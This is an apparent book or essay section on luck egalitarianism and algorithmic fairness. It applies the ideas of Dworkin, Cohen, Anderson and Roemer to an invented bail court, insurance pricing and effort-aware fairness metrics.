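Rawls supplied the starting point for luck egalitarianism in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he compared birth to two lotteries, a social one for family and class and a natural one for talent. He thought that even a society that opened every career to everyone would be unjust, because people's shares would still depend on factors "so arbitrary from a moral point of view". But his own principle lets the lucky gain from their luck if the worst off gain too.

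Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck in 1981. He defined option luck as the outcome of a deliberate gamble, in which a person takes a risk that he or she "should have anticipated and might have declined". Brute luck is "how risks fall out that are not in that sense deliberate gambles". Losing money on a lottery ticket is bad option luck, and going blind from a genetic condition is bad brute luck. Dworkin thought that justice requires compensation for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If the blind person could have bought suitable cover at a reasonable price and decided not to, being poorer as a result is option luck. Where nobody can buy such cover, Dworkin would have the state provide the cover people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk.

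Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, put the aim more broadly. Egalitarians want to "eliminate involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage to a person that doesn't appropriately reflect "choices that he has made or is making or would make". Cohen's own principle is equal access to advantage, and he uses an example to show why he chose such a vague word. A man's legs are paralyzed, and he can move his arms very well, but they hurt badly afterward. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair even if he were the happiest man in town, so they care about more than happiness. They would also pay for his painkillers, even though he has full use of his arms, so they care about more than resources.

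The words "would make" cover people who wouldn't give up a burdensome part of their lives if they could, such as a believer who accepts the guilt that comes with his religion. A defendant may feel that way about his father and still prefer to do without the ten percentage points that his father's arrest adds to his risk.

*Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (Arneson, 1989) defends a principle that is easier to apply to a decision rule. In Arneson's account, each person starts adulthood facing a tree of possible choices, with every branch leading to a whole life. The value of each life depends on how well it would satisfy the preferences the person would have for themselves after careful, well-informed thought. Opportunity is equal when the best series of choices has the same expected value for everyone, and so do the second best, the third best and the rest. People must also be equally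 able to find and follow the good branches, unless better or worse options offset the difference in ability or they are responsible for it. The principle rests on a simpler norm that inequality is bad, other things equal, when the people with less are in that position "through no voluntary choice or fault of their own".

At the 15% threshold, defendants in the hypothetical court face different decision trees, because a defendant who keeps every court date avoids jail only if his parents have no criminal record.

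Elizabeth Anderson, a critic, later coined the name "luck egalitarianism", as Roemer and Trannoy (2014) note in *Equality of Opportunity*. Dworkin never liked the name. Cohen eventually applied it to himself, according to Miller in *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*.

### Family, friends and neighborhood

Most critics of COMPAS have objected to how it treats Black and white defendants. Binns argued that a luck egalitarian would also object to inequalities that arise from having a family, social circle or neighborhood with more crime, because those inequalities don't result from personal choice. This objection would hold even if none of these features were correlated with race. It applies better to the LSI-R, which gives people a point for a relative's criminal record, since answers about family probably don't enter the COMPAS risk score.

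It also applies unevenly to the three features. Nobody chooses their parents, but people do choose their friends, at least from among the people they meet. Whether someone chose their neighborhood depends largely on what they can afford, and Binns thinks the choice is more likely to be real for people with money. A tool that penalized people only for what they had chosen would have to count the same address against a rich defendant and ignore it for a poor one.

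Some choices may deserve protection too. Binns gives the example of someone who stays in a high-crime neighborhood to improve it. He borrows a suggestion from the philosophers Jens Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen that people should bear the disadvantages they create, but not those they merely redistribute. Suppose a woman moves to a dangerous street to look after her grandmother. She didn't create her grandmother's need for care, and if she hadn't moved, someone else would have had to help or her grandmother would have gone without. A tool that raises her risk score because of her address further disadvantages her for taking on that care.

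Dworkin's definition creates a problem even for features like a missed court date. A defendant who skips a hearing should expect a warrant, but he may not know that a formula will also count the absence against him years later. If the formula is secret, he couldn't have found out how much. So although he chose to skip court, he couldn't have anticipated part of the penalty. The quality of his alternatives also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to a flood. Whichever the farmer picks, most of the loss is brute luck. The same could be true for a defendant who will lose his job if he goes to court and get a warrant if he doesn't.

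### Equal prospects for equally deserving people

Any model makes mistakes, so it will treat some equally deserving people differently. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose a test for when such mistakes are unfair. It has three ingredients:

- J is whatever justifies giving people unequal outcomes. Depending on one's theory of justice, it might be responsibility, need or desert in the ordinary sense.
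- U is the benefit or harm that a person gets from the decision.
- G is the person's group, where membership doesn't justify a different outcome but matters in many areas of social life, as race and sex do.

A decision procedure is fair only if, for every value j of J and every pair of groups g and g′,

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).

E stands for the expected value, which here is an average. The formula means that people with the same value of J, which is whatever justifies unequal outcomes, should have the same statistical prospects whichever group they belong to, though prospects may differ between people with different values of J.

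For the invented court, let U be 1 for release and 0 for jail, so a group's average U is the share of its members the court releases. Let G be whether one of the defendant's parents was arrested. The two obvious candidates for J are whether the defendant missed an earlier court date and whether the defendant would come to this hearing.

| Share released among defendants who... | Parent arrested, 15% threshold | Parent not arrested, 15% threshold | Parent arrested, 25% threshold | Parent not arrested, 25% threshold |
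|---|---|---|---|---|
| never missed a date | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| missed an earlier date | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| would come to this hearing | 0% | 87% | 57% | 87% |
| would miss this hearing | 0% | 63% | 33% | 63% |

If J is the defendant's own record, the first two rows apply. The court is unfair at the 15% threshold and fair at 25%, the same results as in the earlier test of whether it penalizes anyone for a parent's arrest.

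If J is whether the defendant would come to the hearing, the last two rows matter, and the court fails the test at both thresholds. With the 25% threshold, it penalizes nobody for a parent's arrest, but it releases only 57% of the reliable defendants with an arrested parent, compared with 87% of the other reliable defendants, because more of those with an arrested parent have missed a court date before. Computer scientists call this version of the test separation, and it is hard to satisfy. The court could release about 87% of the reliable defendants in both groups if it released 137 of the 200 people in the bottom row, chosen at random. But it would then release 79% of the unreliable defendants with an arrested parent and only 63% of the other unreliable defendants, and it would release people with a 40% risk while jailing people with a 30% risk.

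A luck egalitarian wants J to be what people are responsible for, and neither candidate quite measures that. A defendant may have missed the earlier date because of a flood or a sick child. Coming to the next hearing is mostly up to the defendant, but the court doesn't know in advance who will come. Loi and colleagues admit that a decision-maker can usually check separation only in retrospect. In bail, the court can't do even that for the people it jailed, who are the ones with a complaint, because it never finds out whether they would have come.

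The test is also narrower than luck egalitarianism. Suppose a court jailed reliable defendants more often if they were born on even dates. Loi and colleagues would call each unnecessary detention unjust, but they wouldn't call the procedure unfair, because society doesn't treat people born on even dates as a group. A parent's arrest may be more like a birth date than like race, since most people a defendant meets don't know about it. The court would then fail the test only if its use of parents' arrests also put a group such as Black defendants at a disadvantage. That seems likely in the United States, but a luck egalitarian wouldn't need to show it to object.

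Strict equality also faces the leveling-down objection, that it can favor making some people worse off without making anyone better off. With a 12% threshold and no information about parents, for example, the invented court would give all 1,000 defendants the same prospects by jailing them, including the 500 it would release if it knew about their parents. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the objection with two people who could have either 1 and 10 units of something or 1 unit each. Loi and colleagues suggest exploring a version that favors whichever procedure is best for the worst-off group among the equally deserving. That version gives the court no reason to keep the 500 in jail, since jailing them doesn't help the 200. Cohen answers more generally that equality is one value among several, and that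 others sometimes outweigh it.

### Leave the feature out, or make up for it?

Cohen's and Arneson's principles are about how well off people are overall, and neither mentions features. A gain in one area can offset a loss in another, so a luck egalitarian might let a model use an unchosen feature as long as someone compensates the people it disadvantages. The theory might even allow some penalties without compensation. For example, the son of a wealthy embezzler has an arrested parent, but he may have had far better opportunities than most of the people in the top row.

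Insurance is the best case for compensation. Suppose a life insurer has 10,000 customers. It expects to pay out $500 a year for each of 9,900 of them, and $2,000 a year for each of the other 100, who have a parent with a serious inherited illness. If we ignore costs and profit, the insurer would use an accurate model to charge each customer what it expects to pay out for them. If the law bans questions about parents, everyone pays $515. Alternatively, the insurer could keep charging accurate prices and the state could give each of the 100 people $1,500 a year. Either way, the extra cost is $150,000 a year.

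A ban takes that money from whoever buys life insurance, including people with low incomes and bad luck of their own, while the state could instead take it from the people with the most good luck. A ban also makes insurance a bargain for the 100, who may buy more of it. If each bought four policies instead of one, the price would have to rise to about $558. And a ban does nothing for someone whose father has Huntington's disease but who doesn't want life insurance, although she is just as unlucky.

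Compensation requires someone to keep the information, because otherwise nobody would know whom to pay. Kuppler and colleagues recommend separating the prediction from the decision about who gets what, and compensation is a good example of why. A model can use a father's illness to estimate costs, while a separate rule uses the same fact to decide who gets a subsidy.

In practice, the insurer sets its prices and the legislature sets the subsidy, which may be zero. A developer who builds an accurate model on the assumption that someone else will compensate the losers has left them with the loss. In Dworkin's theory, insurance is supposed to give people a fair chance to protect themselves against brute luck, but the woman's brute luck has made insurance expensive for her.

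In insurance, the test proposed by Loi and colleagues can count against the ban. They mention an argument that a higher premium entitles a customer to more from the insurer. On that argument, J is the premium and U is what the insurer pays out, so people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims. Under the ban, everyone pays $515, but customers with a sick parent can expect $2,000 in claims and the others $500, so the ban would be unfair to the others. A luck egalitarian can reject this argument, because what people pay under accurate pricing already depends partly on their parents. But the argument shows that the formula can't determine what counts as a justification.

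Compensation works less well for bail. At the $100 a day suggested earlier, each of the 200 defendants would get $3,000 for a month in jail that they never agreed to exchange for money. Binns describes the view, associated with the philosopher Michael Walzer, that different areas of life have their own rules of fairness and that gains in one may not make up for losses in another. Most people would agree, for example, that a government may not take away someone's vote because of a parent's arrest, even if it pays them for the loss. Freedom before trial seems closer to a vote than to an insurance premium, so a luck egalitarian has good reason to keep the feature from deciding who goes to jail. The court could still use it to decide who gets a reminder or a ride.

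### Other people's bad luck

If the court releases the 200, 40 of them will miss their hearings. Witnesses will have taken a day off work for nothing, and victims will have to wait longer for a trial. If the model predicts violence rather than missed hearings, someone may get hurt. The people harmed didn't choose the risk either, so their losses are also brute luck. Excluding the feature therefore moves bad luck from one group to another.

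The same thing happens in insurance, but it matters less there. Luck egalitarians generally think that compensation should come from other people's undeserved good fortune. Customers with healthy parents have been lucky, and a ban makes them share a little of that luck. Someone attacked by a released defendant hasn't been lucky in any relevant way. If most victims live near the defendants, as seems likely, some of them will also have parents who have been arrested.

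So besides considering the complaint of the 200, a luck egalitarian has to compare the burdens. In the invented court, the comparison favors release, since most of the 200 would have come anyway and a month in jail is far worse than a wasted morning. If the feature accurately predicted murder instead, the comparison might favor jail. Luck egalitarianism concerns how people end up, so by itself it gives no reason to treat the harm the court inflicts differently from the harm it fails to prevent. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs another principle, such as a side constraint.

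One version of the theory gives the 200 a stronger claim. Peter Vallentyne argues that justice requires equally good prospects early in life, but not compensation for everything that happens later. If two people start with equally good opportunities and the same risk of malaria, the one who catches it has no claim of justice against the other. By the same reasoning, if everyone in a county faced about the same small risk of being a released defendant's victim, the risk would create no unfairness, though crime isn't spread so evenly. But growing up with a parent who gets arrested gives someone worse prospects from the start. This version also has the awkward implication that a caste society would be just if it assigned babies to castes by a fair lottery.

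In child protection, the competing claims can arise within one family. Neither the mother who has a mental illness nor the child who depends on her chose their situation. An agency that ignores the illness may leave the child in danger, but if it acts on the illness too readily, both of them suffer. A luck egalitarian should probably ask first whether help at home would make both better off, since then neither has to bear the other's bad luck.

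### Anderson's objections

*What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) argues that luck egalitarians have misunderstood the purpose of equality. Egalitarian movements fought against hierarchies in which some people dominated, excluded or exploited others, rather than trying to correct the unfairness of the universe.

Her first objection is that the theory is too harsh to people who make bad choices. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which Anderson attributes to Eric Rakowski, an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn has no claim of justice to be kept alive at public expense. People who give up paid work to care for relatives also fare badly, because they chose to do so. In the invented court, this objection concerns the 300 people who have missed a court date. Luck egalitarians defend the 200, but once they have classified a missed date as a choice,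 they may have no objection to how badly the court treats someone for it.

Anderson also objects to how the theory treats the people it helps. She imagines a State Equality Board sending out compensation with letters telling disabled people that their lives are less worth living and untalented people that nobody wants what they have to offer. Even without the letters, she argues, people would be paid on the grounds that they are inferior, which shows them pity rather than the respect that justice requires.

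A third problem is that officials would have to judge how responsible each person was. If a soldier took up smoking in combat and later gets lung cancer, someone must decide whether he should have resisted harder. A bail court would have to do the same for every missed court date, and defendants would learn to describe themselves as helpless. Anderson thinks such judgments are intrusive and demeaning and reward people for denying responsibility.

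Luck egalitarians have replied to all of this, and Christiano (1999) argues that they needn't accept Anderson's description of their view. Few of them are as strict as Rakowski. Arneson points out that foresight and self-control depend partly on genes and on having had decent parents, so we may owe some protection to people who choose badly. Marc Fleurbaey adds a minimum that everyone should have, so that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet still gets treatment after a crash. Others hold that we should treat the driver out of kindness, even though justice doesn't require it. That reply seems weaker, because it makes his medical care a favor.

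The objection about pity is strong when the state compensates people for being unattractive, but weaker when an institution imposed the disadvantage. The court could write to one of the 200 that it had jailed him because of someone else's record and owed him something for it, without saying that anything was wrong with him. He might still find the letter insulting, but because of what the court did. A subsidy for the woman whose father has Huntington's disease is a harder case, since she would have to tell officials about the illness to claim it.

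In reply to the third objection, luck egalitarians can say that intrusive questions are a reason to pursue equality less thoroughly, but that equality still matters. This is Cohen's point again that equality can give way to other values. They also object to Anderson's alternative, which guarantees everyone enough to live as an equal citizen. Suppose everyone already has that much, and a government could give some extra money either to the people with the worst lives or to those with the best. Anderson's principle doesn't favor either group, and many people find that hard to accept.

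### What a relational egalitarian would ask

Anderson's view is a form of relational egalitarianism, which holds that equality is about how people stand toward one another. A relational egalitarian would first ask whether the invented court treats some people as a lower class of citizen, and whether it could justify its rule to them on terms they could accept as equals, rather than sort features into chosen and unchosen.

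Using a parent's arrest as a predictor does badly on this test. Anderson says that egalitarians reject distinctions of moral worth based on family membership and inherited status, among other things. The court may not believe that the 200 are worth less than anyone else, but it puts them in a worse legal position because of their families, which looks much like inherited status. They would also need a real chance to answer. A defendant can explain why he missed a hearing, but he can say little about his father's arrest beyond pointing out that it wasn't his own.

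Under this view, the 300 people who have missed a court date are entitled to more than under strict luck egalitarianism. They too should get a hearing in which the court listens to them, and a penalty that doesn't push them out of ordinary life. Losing a job and a home for missing one court date might push them out, even if they freely chose to miss it.

A relational egalitarian would mainly ask whether people need the insurance to take part in society as equals. People need medical care for this much more than they need a large life insurance policy, so a relational egalitarian could accept roughly the line that American law draws between health and life insurance, even though both kinds of insurer would be using the same unchosen fact. A luck egalitarian would find that line harder to defend.

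Anderson allows treating people as inferiors only to punish crimes justly or to defend against violence. Jailing someone to prevent a missed hearing does neither. A court that predicted violence could claim to be defending others, but people normally defend themselves against someone who is threatening them. A defendant whose estimated risk is high partly because his father was arrested may not have threatened anyone.

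## Can an algorithm separate choice from circumstance?

Luck egalitarians want people to bear the results of their choices but not of their circumstances, so a model built on their view would have to tell the two apart. A parent's arrest is clearly a circumstance, but the defendant's own record is harder to classify. In the invented court, defendants with an arrested parent are three times as likely as the others to have missed a court date, and carelessness is unlikely to be the only reason.

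Choice and circumstance are even harder to separate in prior arrests, because circumstances can raise the number in two ways. Growing up where there are few jobs may lead someone to commit more offenses, and police there may also make more arrests for the same conduct. A court file usually shows only the total number of arrests, without distinguishing these effects.

### Comparing people with others like them

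The economist John Roemer doesn't try to divide each person's record into a chosen part and an unchosen part. He compares people only with others whose circumstances were similar. His method has five steps:

1. Pick the outcome to equalize, such as income or life expectancy.
2. List the circumstances that affect it and that people shouldn't have to answer for.
3. Sort people into "types", so that everyone in a type has roughly the same circumstances.
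4. Rank the members of each type by how well they did, and treat a person's rank as their degree of effort.
5. Choose the policy that brings people at the same rank in different types as close together as possible, at the highest level possible.

In a 1995 essay for Boston Review, Roemer applied this to smoking. Suppose the median smoker has smoked for 8 years among 60-year-old white women who are college professors, and for 30 years among 60-year-old Black men who are steelworkers. Roemer would say that these two smokers have behaved equally responsibly, so if the public pays for the professor's lung cancer treatment, it should also pay for the steelworker's. In his view, a steelworker is responsible for smoking more or less than other steelworkers, but not for how much steelworkers in general smoke. If every one of them had smoked for 30 years, Roemer would conclude that none had a real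 opportunity not to.

In symbols, let v(t, p, φ) be the outcome under policy φ for the person at rank p in type t. At any single rank, the best policy does the most for whichever type is worst off there. One policy can't usually do this at every rank, so Roemer averages over the ranks and chooses φ to maximize

∫₀¹ minₜ v(t, p, φ) dp.

The minimum protects people from bad circumstances. The integral, which is an average over ranks, lets people who tried less end up with less.

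Roemer assumes that more effort always produces a better outcome and that effort explains whatever circumstances and policy don't, so nobody has to observe effort directly. He admits that this counts luck as effort. A man arrested by mistake would drop in the ranking as if he had done something wrong.

### Two men with three arrests

Imagine two men, Ray and Tom, with three arrests each. Ray comes from a heavily policed neighborhood, where three arrests puts him at the 50th percentile of his type. Tom comes from a quiet suburb, where the same number puts him at the 80th. An ordinary model would treat their arrest records as identical, but Roemer's method treats Tom's as worse, because most men with his background have fewer arrests, while Ray's record is typical for his. The method equates Tom's effort with that of a man at the 80th percentile of Ray's type, who might have six arrests.

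The invented court can rank its defendants in the same way, with two types defined by whether a parent was arrested. In this table, a higher rank means better conduct, and people with identical records all get the midpoint of the ranks they occupy.

| Parent arrested | Missed an earlier date | Defendants | Effort rank within type | Risk of failing to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 200 | 75th percentile | 20% |
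| No | No | 500 | 58th percentile | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 25th percentile | 40% |
| No | Yes | 100 | 8th percentile | 30% |

The 200 defendants whom the court jails only because of a parent's arrest rank best, because they have kept a clean record in a group where half have not.

But an effort rank doesn't predict whether someone will miss a hearing. If the court jailed the bottom sixth of each type, it would jail all 100 people in the last row and 67 of the 200 in the row above. It would have to pick the 67 by lot, because all 200 have the same file. The other 133 would go home with a 40% risk of missing their hearing, while people with a 30% risk stayed in jail. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) raises this problem for lenders, who need customers who will repay, even if others would have repaid had their lives gone differently.

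Ranking works better when the decision is meant to give people an opportunity. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes an imaginary college that admits applicants from two groups if they reach the 80th percentile of their own group's test scores. An admitted student from the disadvantaged group will probably have to work harder than the others to do well, so a college that followed Rawls would also offer her tutoring or a scholarship. A court could similarly use effort ranks to award places in a job program, where a mistake wouldn't put anyone in jail.

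### Who draws the types?

Ray's rank depends on which other people are in his type, so it can change even when his behavior doesn't. Suppose half the men in his type had a parent who was arrested, and three arrests is the 30th percentile among those men and the 70th among the rest. An analyst who splits the type this way would move Ray to the 30th percentile if he had a parent who was arrested, and to the 70th otherwise. An analyst who instead ignores neighborhood and merges Ray's type with Tom's would put both men at the 65th, assuming the two types are the same size.

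In practice the choice can matter a lot. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts calculated how the United States should have divided its school budget, then about $2,500 per pupil, to equalize the earning power of young men who were 16 in the late 1960s. When they sorted pupils only by their parents' education, the best policy spent $5,360 on each pupil with the least educated parents and $1,110 on each with the most educated. Yet it would hardly have changed racial inequality, lowering Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth of earners only from 38.1% to 35.3%.

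They then sorted pupils by both race and parents' education. The recommended spending became $16,260 for Black pupils with more educated parents, $8,840 for Black pupils with less educated parents, and $679 for white pupils with the most educated parents. The first group got the most partly because it was small, so helping it cost little. When pupils were sorted by parents' education alone, the method had treated the effects of race as differences in effort.

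Roemer calls this a politically conservative feature of his method, since any circumstance missing from the list counts as effort. Listing more circumstances would help, but each type would then have too few people to rank them reliably. *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* gives an example in which five circumstances produce 128 types. A population of a million would average about 8,000 people per type, while the invented court's 1,000 defendants would average about eight.

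Statistical methods can help with this tradeoff. *The roots of inequality* (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2023) measures unequal opportunity in 31 European countries using regression trees, which repeatedly split a population wherever the split best improves predictions. An earlier version (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2021) found that arbitrary choices of model could bias the estimates and change how countries ranked. A tree can show that splitting by parents' education improves the predictions, but someone still has to choose which facts count as circumstances, because the method would also split by a person's own choices if that improved the predictions.

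Roemer leaves that list of circumstances to each society, and expects the United States to choose a shorter one than Sweden. He calls the theory political rather than metaphysical because it applies a society's views about responsibility whether or not they are true. This is awkward in a criminal court, because a county that sends most of its patrols to Ray's neighborhood would also decide whether heavy patrols count as a circumstance, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that they don't.

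Even with a perfect list, it isn't clear that equal ranks mean equal effort. David Jenkins criticizes Roemer for taking for granted that we can compare effort between people in radically unequal circumstances. The method assumes that all the types would show the same spread of effort if their circumstances were the same. Ranks also depend on what other people do. If the other men in Tom's suburb become more law-abiding, his rank gets worse even though he hasn't changed.

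Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that choice and circumstance can be separated even for one person. They imagine a child from a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and practices hard. Her family notices and trains her more, which leads her to practice more. Her skill comes from both her family and her own work, and no calculation can determine how much comes from each. They think this matters mainly when circumstances help or hurt people in almost every area of life. An arrest record often hurts people in that way, since employers and landlords may ask about it too.

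Sorting people into types also requires private information about them, which is one of Anderson's objections to luck egalitarianism. Roemer replies with the example of a health ministry that wants poor people to live as long as rich people. Both groups get cancer, but only poor people get tuberculosis. The ministry can spend more on treating tuberculosis without any doctor asking about a patient's income, and it can learn how much to spend by studying a small random sample. Similarly, a county could run a free bus to the courthouse from the neighborhoods where most people miss their hearings. The county would need to know how circumstances affect attendance, but it wouldn't need to classify each rider.

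### Choosing which influences to remove

Ranking within types is meant to remove all of a circumstance's influence on a record. Causal methods let a designer remove only part of it.

They start from a structural causal model, an idea that *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) traces to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable in the model has an equation, v = f(pa, u), where pa stands for the variable's direct causes within the model and u for influences from outside it. The designer draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. A causal path is a chain of arrows followed in the direction they point.

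In the invented court, suppose that a parent's arrest affects a defendant's risk both directly and by making the defendant more likely to have missed an earlier court date. Suppose too that nothing outside the model affects more than one of these variables. Defendants with an arrested parent have an average risk of 30%, compared with 13.3% for the others, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. The direct path accounts for 10 of those points. The path through the missed date accounts for the other 6.7, because a parent's arrest raises the chance of having missed a date from one in six to one in two, and a missed date adds 20 points to the risk.

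A designer who objects only to the direct path would subtract the ten points, which leaves every defendant at 10% or 30% depending on their own record. A designer who objects to both paths also has to ask who would have missed the earlier date even if their parent had not been arrested. If a parent's arrest never makes anyone more reliable, then 67 of the 200 people in the bottom row of the court's original table would have missed it anyway, and 133 would not. The files don't show which people are in which group, so the model could give all 200 the average estimate of 10% + 20%/3, or about 16.7%. A court with a 25% threshold would then release them all, although 80 of them would still miss their hearings.

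With good data, a statistician may be able to measure the influence of each causal path, but measurement can't show which paths are objectionable. Suppose one defendant's family lost its car because his father went to jail, and he couldn't get to court. Most people would excuse him. Suppose another defendant grew up despising courts because his father went to jail, and he stayed home on principle. In both cases the father's jailing led to the missed court date, but it is much less clear that we should excuse the second defendant.

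Philosophers disagree about cases like the second one. In Boston Review, Roemer describes a child from a poor home without books who comes to see little value in education and regards this attitude as part of who he is. On Roemer's reading, Dworkin would hold the child responsible for his resulting low income because the child identifies with the preference that led to it. Roemer would compensate him because he had no control over what formed the preference. Dworkin and Roemer could agree on the whole diagram, including its numbers, and still give the designer opposite instructions.

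The diagram can also be wrong. Carey and Wu note that researchers using these models often assume that they know the complete diagram. If poverty leads both to parents' arrests and to missed hearings, but the court doesn't record poverty, the model will attribute some of poverty's effects to the parent's arrest and subtract the wrong amount.

The path through policing is morally simpler. If police made two of Ray's three arrests only because they patrol his street so often, those arrests don't show that he behaved worse than Tom, whatever we think about responsibility. But to remove their influence, someone would have to estimate how often people in Tom's suburb do the same things without being arrested.

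### Measuring the effort someone has already made

In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to measure effort from how a person's record changes over time. They begin with two people with identical résumés, one of whom had to work much harder to earn theirs. Most fairness tests would treat the two as the same.

Their measure builds on a philosophical account of effort as force applied against resistance. In physics, force equals mass times acceleration, so they define effort as inertia times acceleration. Inertia stands for disadvantages outside a person's control, such as growing up poor. Acceleration is the trend in a feature the model uses, such as income or arrests.

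If someone earns $60,000, then $90,000, then $100,000 in successive years, their annual income is rising more slowly each year. Its acceleration is therefore negative, which would wrongly suggest negative effort. The researchers instead use the running total, which goes from $60,000 to $150,000 to $250,000. It grows by $90,000 and then by $100,000, so its acceleration is $10,000, which equals the latest rise in annual income.

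With m for inertia and A for average acceleration, effort is

E = m × σ(A) for income, and E = m × [1 − σ(A)] for arrests,

where σ(A) = 1/(1 + e^−A) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Without that step, when two people's incomes fell by the same amount, the more disadvantaged one would get the lower effort score.

The formula for arrests gives some odd results. If a man's arrests fall from three to two, one and none over four years, A is −1 and his effort is 0.73 × m. If they rise from none to three, his effort is 0.27 × m. A man with no arrests in any of the four years gets only 0.50 × m, less than the man whose arrests fell from three to none.

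The choice of inertia creates a bigger problem. The data didn't include anyone's childhood income, so the researchers set m to the child poverty rate for each person's race, divided by the highest rate. This makes m 1 for Black people and one third for white people. A Black defendant whose arrests rise by one a year then gets an effort score of 0.27, while a white defendant whose arrests fall by one a year gets 0.24. Nguyen and colleagues call race an imperfect proxy, and they designed the measure to audit models, not to score defendants. Still, an audit that used it would treat the two defendants as making about the same effort.

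The researchers add effort to two existing kinds of fairness test, which Binns (2020) describes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, and its main difficulty is deciding who counts as similar. Group fairness compares results between groups such as men and women. In the new individual test, the distance between persons i and j is

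d = √(α(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)² + (1 − α)(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)²),

where S is based on the person's total arrests or income and α sets how much effort counts. A model loses points whenever its risk predictions for two people are further apart than d. The new group test sorts people into bands of similar effort and compares each group's average predicted risk within each band.

Nguyen and colleagues tried both tests on models that predicted which of 704 American households would carry unpaid credit card balances. On the individual test, where 1 is perfect, a random forest scored 0.91, logistic regression 0.88 and XGBoost 0.80. The random forest's average predictions for men and women were almost the same overall, but the group test showed that it was one of the least equal models among people with higher effort scores. A simpler test had missed this disparity, which would matter to a bank that wants to encourage people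 to improve their finances.

### What 149 people thought

The researchers also tested whether ordinary people care about trends when they judge fairness. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 149 American residents with bachelor's degrees. Each participant saw graphs of either defendants' arrests or households' incomes over four years. Some pairs of graphs had similar trends but different totals, and others had similar totals but different trends. Participants rated how much each pair differed in trend, in total and overall. They also gave each defendant or household the risk score they considered fair.

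| | Correlation with difference in trend | Correlation with difference in total |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests: overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Arrests: gap between fair risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Income: overall difference | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Income: gap between fair risk scores | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trends mattered more than totals in every comparison, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. Participants gave somewhat more weight to total arrests than to total income.

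The study is good evidence that people notice whether someone's record is getting better or worse. It is much weaker evidence for the effort formula, because it tested only the trend. Participants learned nothing about anyone's childhood, so their answers can't show whether people would want to multiply that trend by a measure of disadvantage.

Participants may have been predicting outcomes rather than judging effort. They were giving risk scores, and a defendant whose arrests are rising may seem more likely to be arrested next year. One participant explained that the end of the graph mattered because that was when a bank would make its decision, which sounds like reasoning about prediction. Rating the trend and the total just before the overall difference may also have led participants to focus on those two features.

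### What a person could still change

Most earlier attempts to include effort in fairness tests relied on recourse, the steps a rejected applicant could still take to be accepted. Some researchers set a limit on effort and compare how many people in each group could succeed within it. Others compare how much effort each group would need to reach the same rate of success.

Nguyen and colleagues object that recourse depends on the model. If a bank lowers its threshold, a rejected applicant needs to do less to qualify, but the work she has already done hasn't changed. Recourse is also undefined for accepted applicants, so it can't be used to compare their efforts with those of rejected applicants.

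Recourse and past effort can give opposite answers. At the 15% threshold, the 200 defendants with a clean record and an arrested parent have no recourse, since they can't undo the parent's arrest, but they rank highest for effort on Roemer's method. A loan applicant who could qualify tomorrow by closing an unused account has easy recourse, even if he has never made any effort with his finances. Recourse is more useful to someone who wants advice, while past effort matters more to someone who says the decision was unfair given everything he had already done.

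### If the ability to try is also unchosen

Both Roemer's ranks and the effort formula give people credit for trying. But as Rawls and Arneson pointed out, the ability to try is partly a matter of luck. Roemer's method has no natural place to stop adding such facts to the list of circumstances. In Boston Review, he says that an inborn tendency to nicotine addiction should count as a circumstance once doctors can measure it.

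Each circumstance added to the list changes what people owe one another. When Roemer and his collaborators calculated the income tax that would best equalize opportunity, treating IQ as a circumstance alongside parents' education raised the best marginal tax rate from 47% to 70% in the Netherlands and from 65% to 72% in the United States. If the list grew until it explained everything about each person, everyone would be the only member of their type, with nobody to compare them with and so no effort left to measure.

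Roemer is a compatibilist, meaning he believes that people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has causes beyond their control. He generally holds people responsible for what they decide to do after calm, conscious thought. He strongly opposed a collaborator's suggestion to use brain scans as circumstances. He reasoned that every action has some corresponding brain state, so finding one doesn't excuse anybody. He would let a scan excuse someone only if it came with a theory of how that brain state caused the action.

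On this view, a defendant who thinks it over and decides to watch a game instead of going to court is responsible for missing the hearing, but someone who misses it during a psychotic episode isn't. Roemer also thinks that nobody is responsible for what they did before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, so all of it counts as circumstance. A risk tool that followed this rule couldn't raise an adult's score for an arrest at 14, but COMPAS counts early delinquency toward its score for general reoffending.

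Skeptics about free will reply that being able to think calmly is also a matter of luck. Compatibilists can answer, much as Nozick did about desert, that people's decisions can be their own even if they didn't choose their character. Roemer acknowledges that if the skeptics are right, equal outcomes would be a more appealing goal than equal opportunity.

A skeptic can still hold people to rules in a weaker sense, because the threat of a penalty may get people to court even if nobody deserves to be penalized. But if jailing the 200 did enough good, the skeptic would need an objection that didn't depend on desert.

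## Is lack of choice what makes the penalty wrong?

The principle that it is wrong to penalize people for features they didn't choose has clear counterexamples. People who object to jailing the 200 defendants with clean records usually rely on this principle when they say that nobody chooses their parents.

A licensing office that refuses a driving license to someone born blind penalizes her for a feature she didn't choose, and almost everyone thinks it should. An employer who turns a man away because he converted to Islam last year wrongs him, even though he chose to convert after months of thought.

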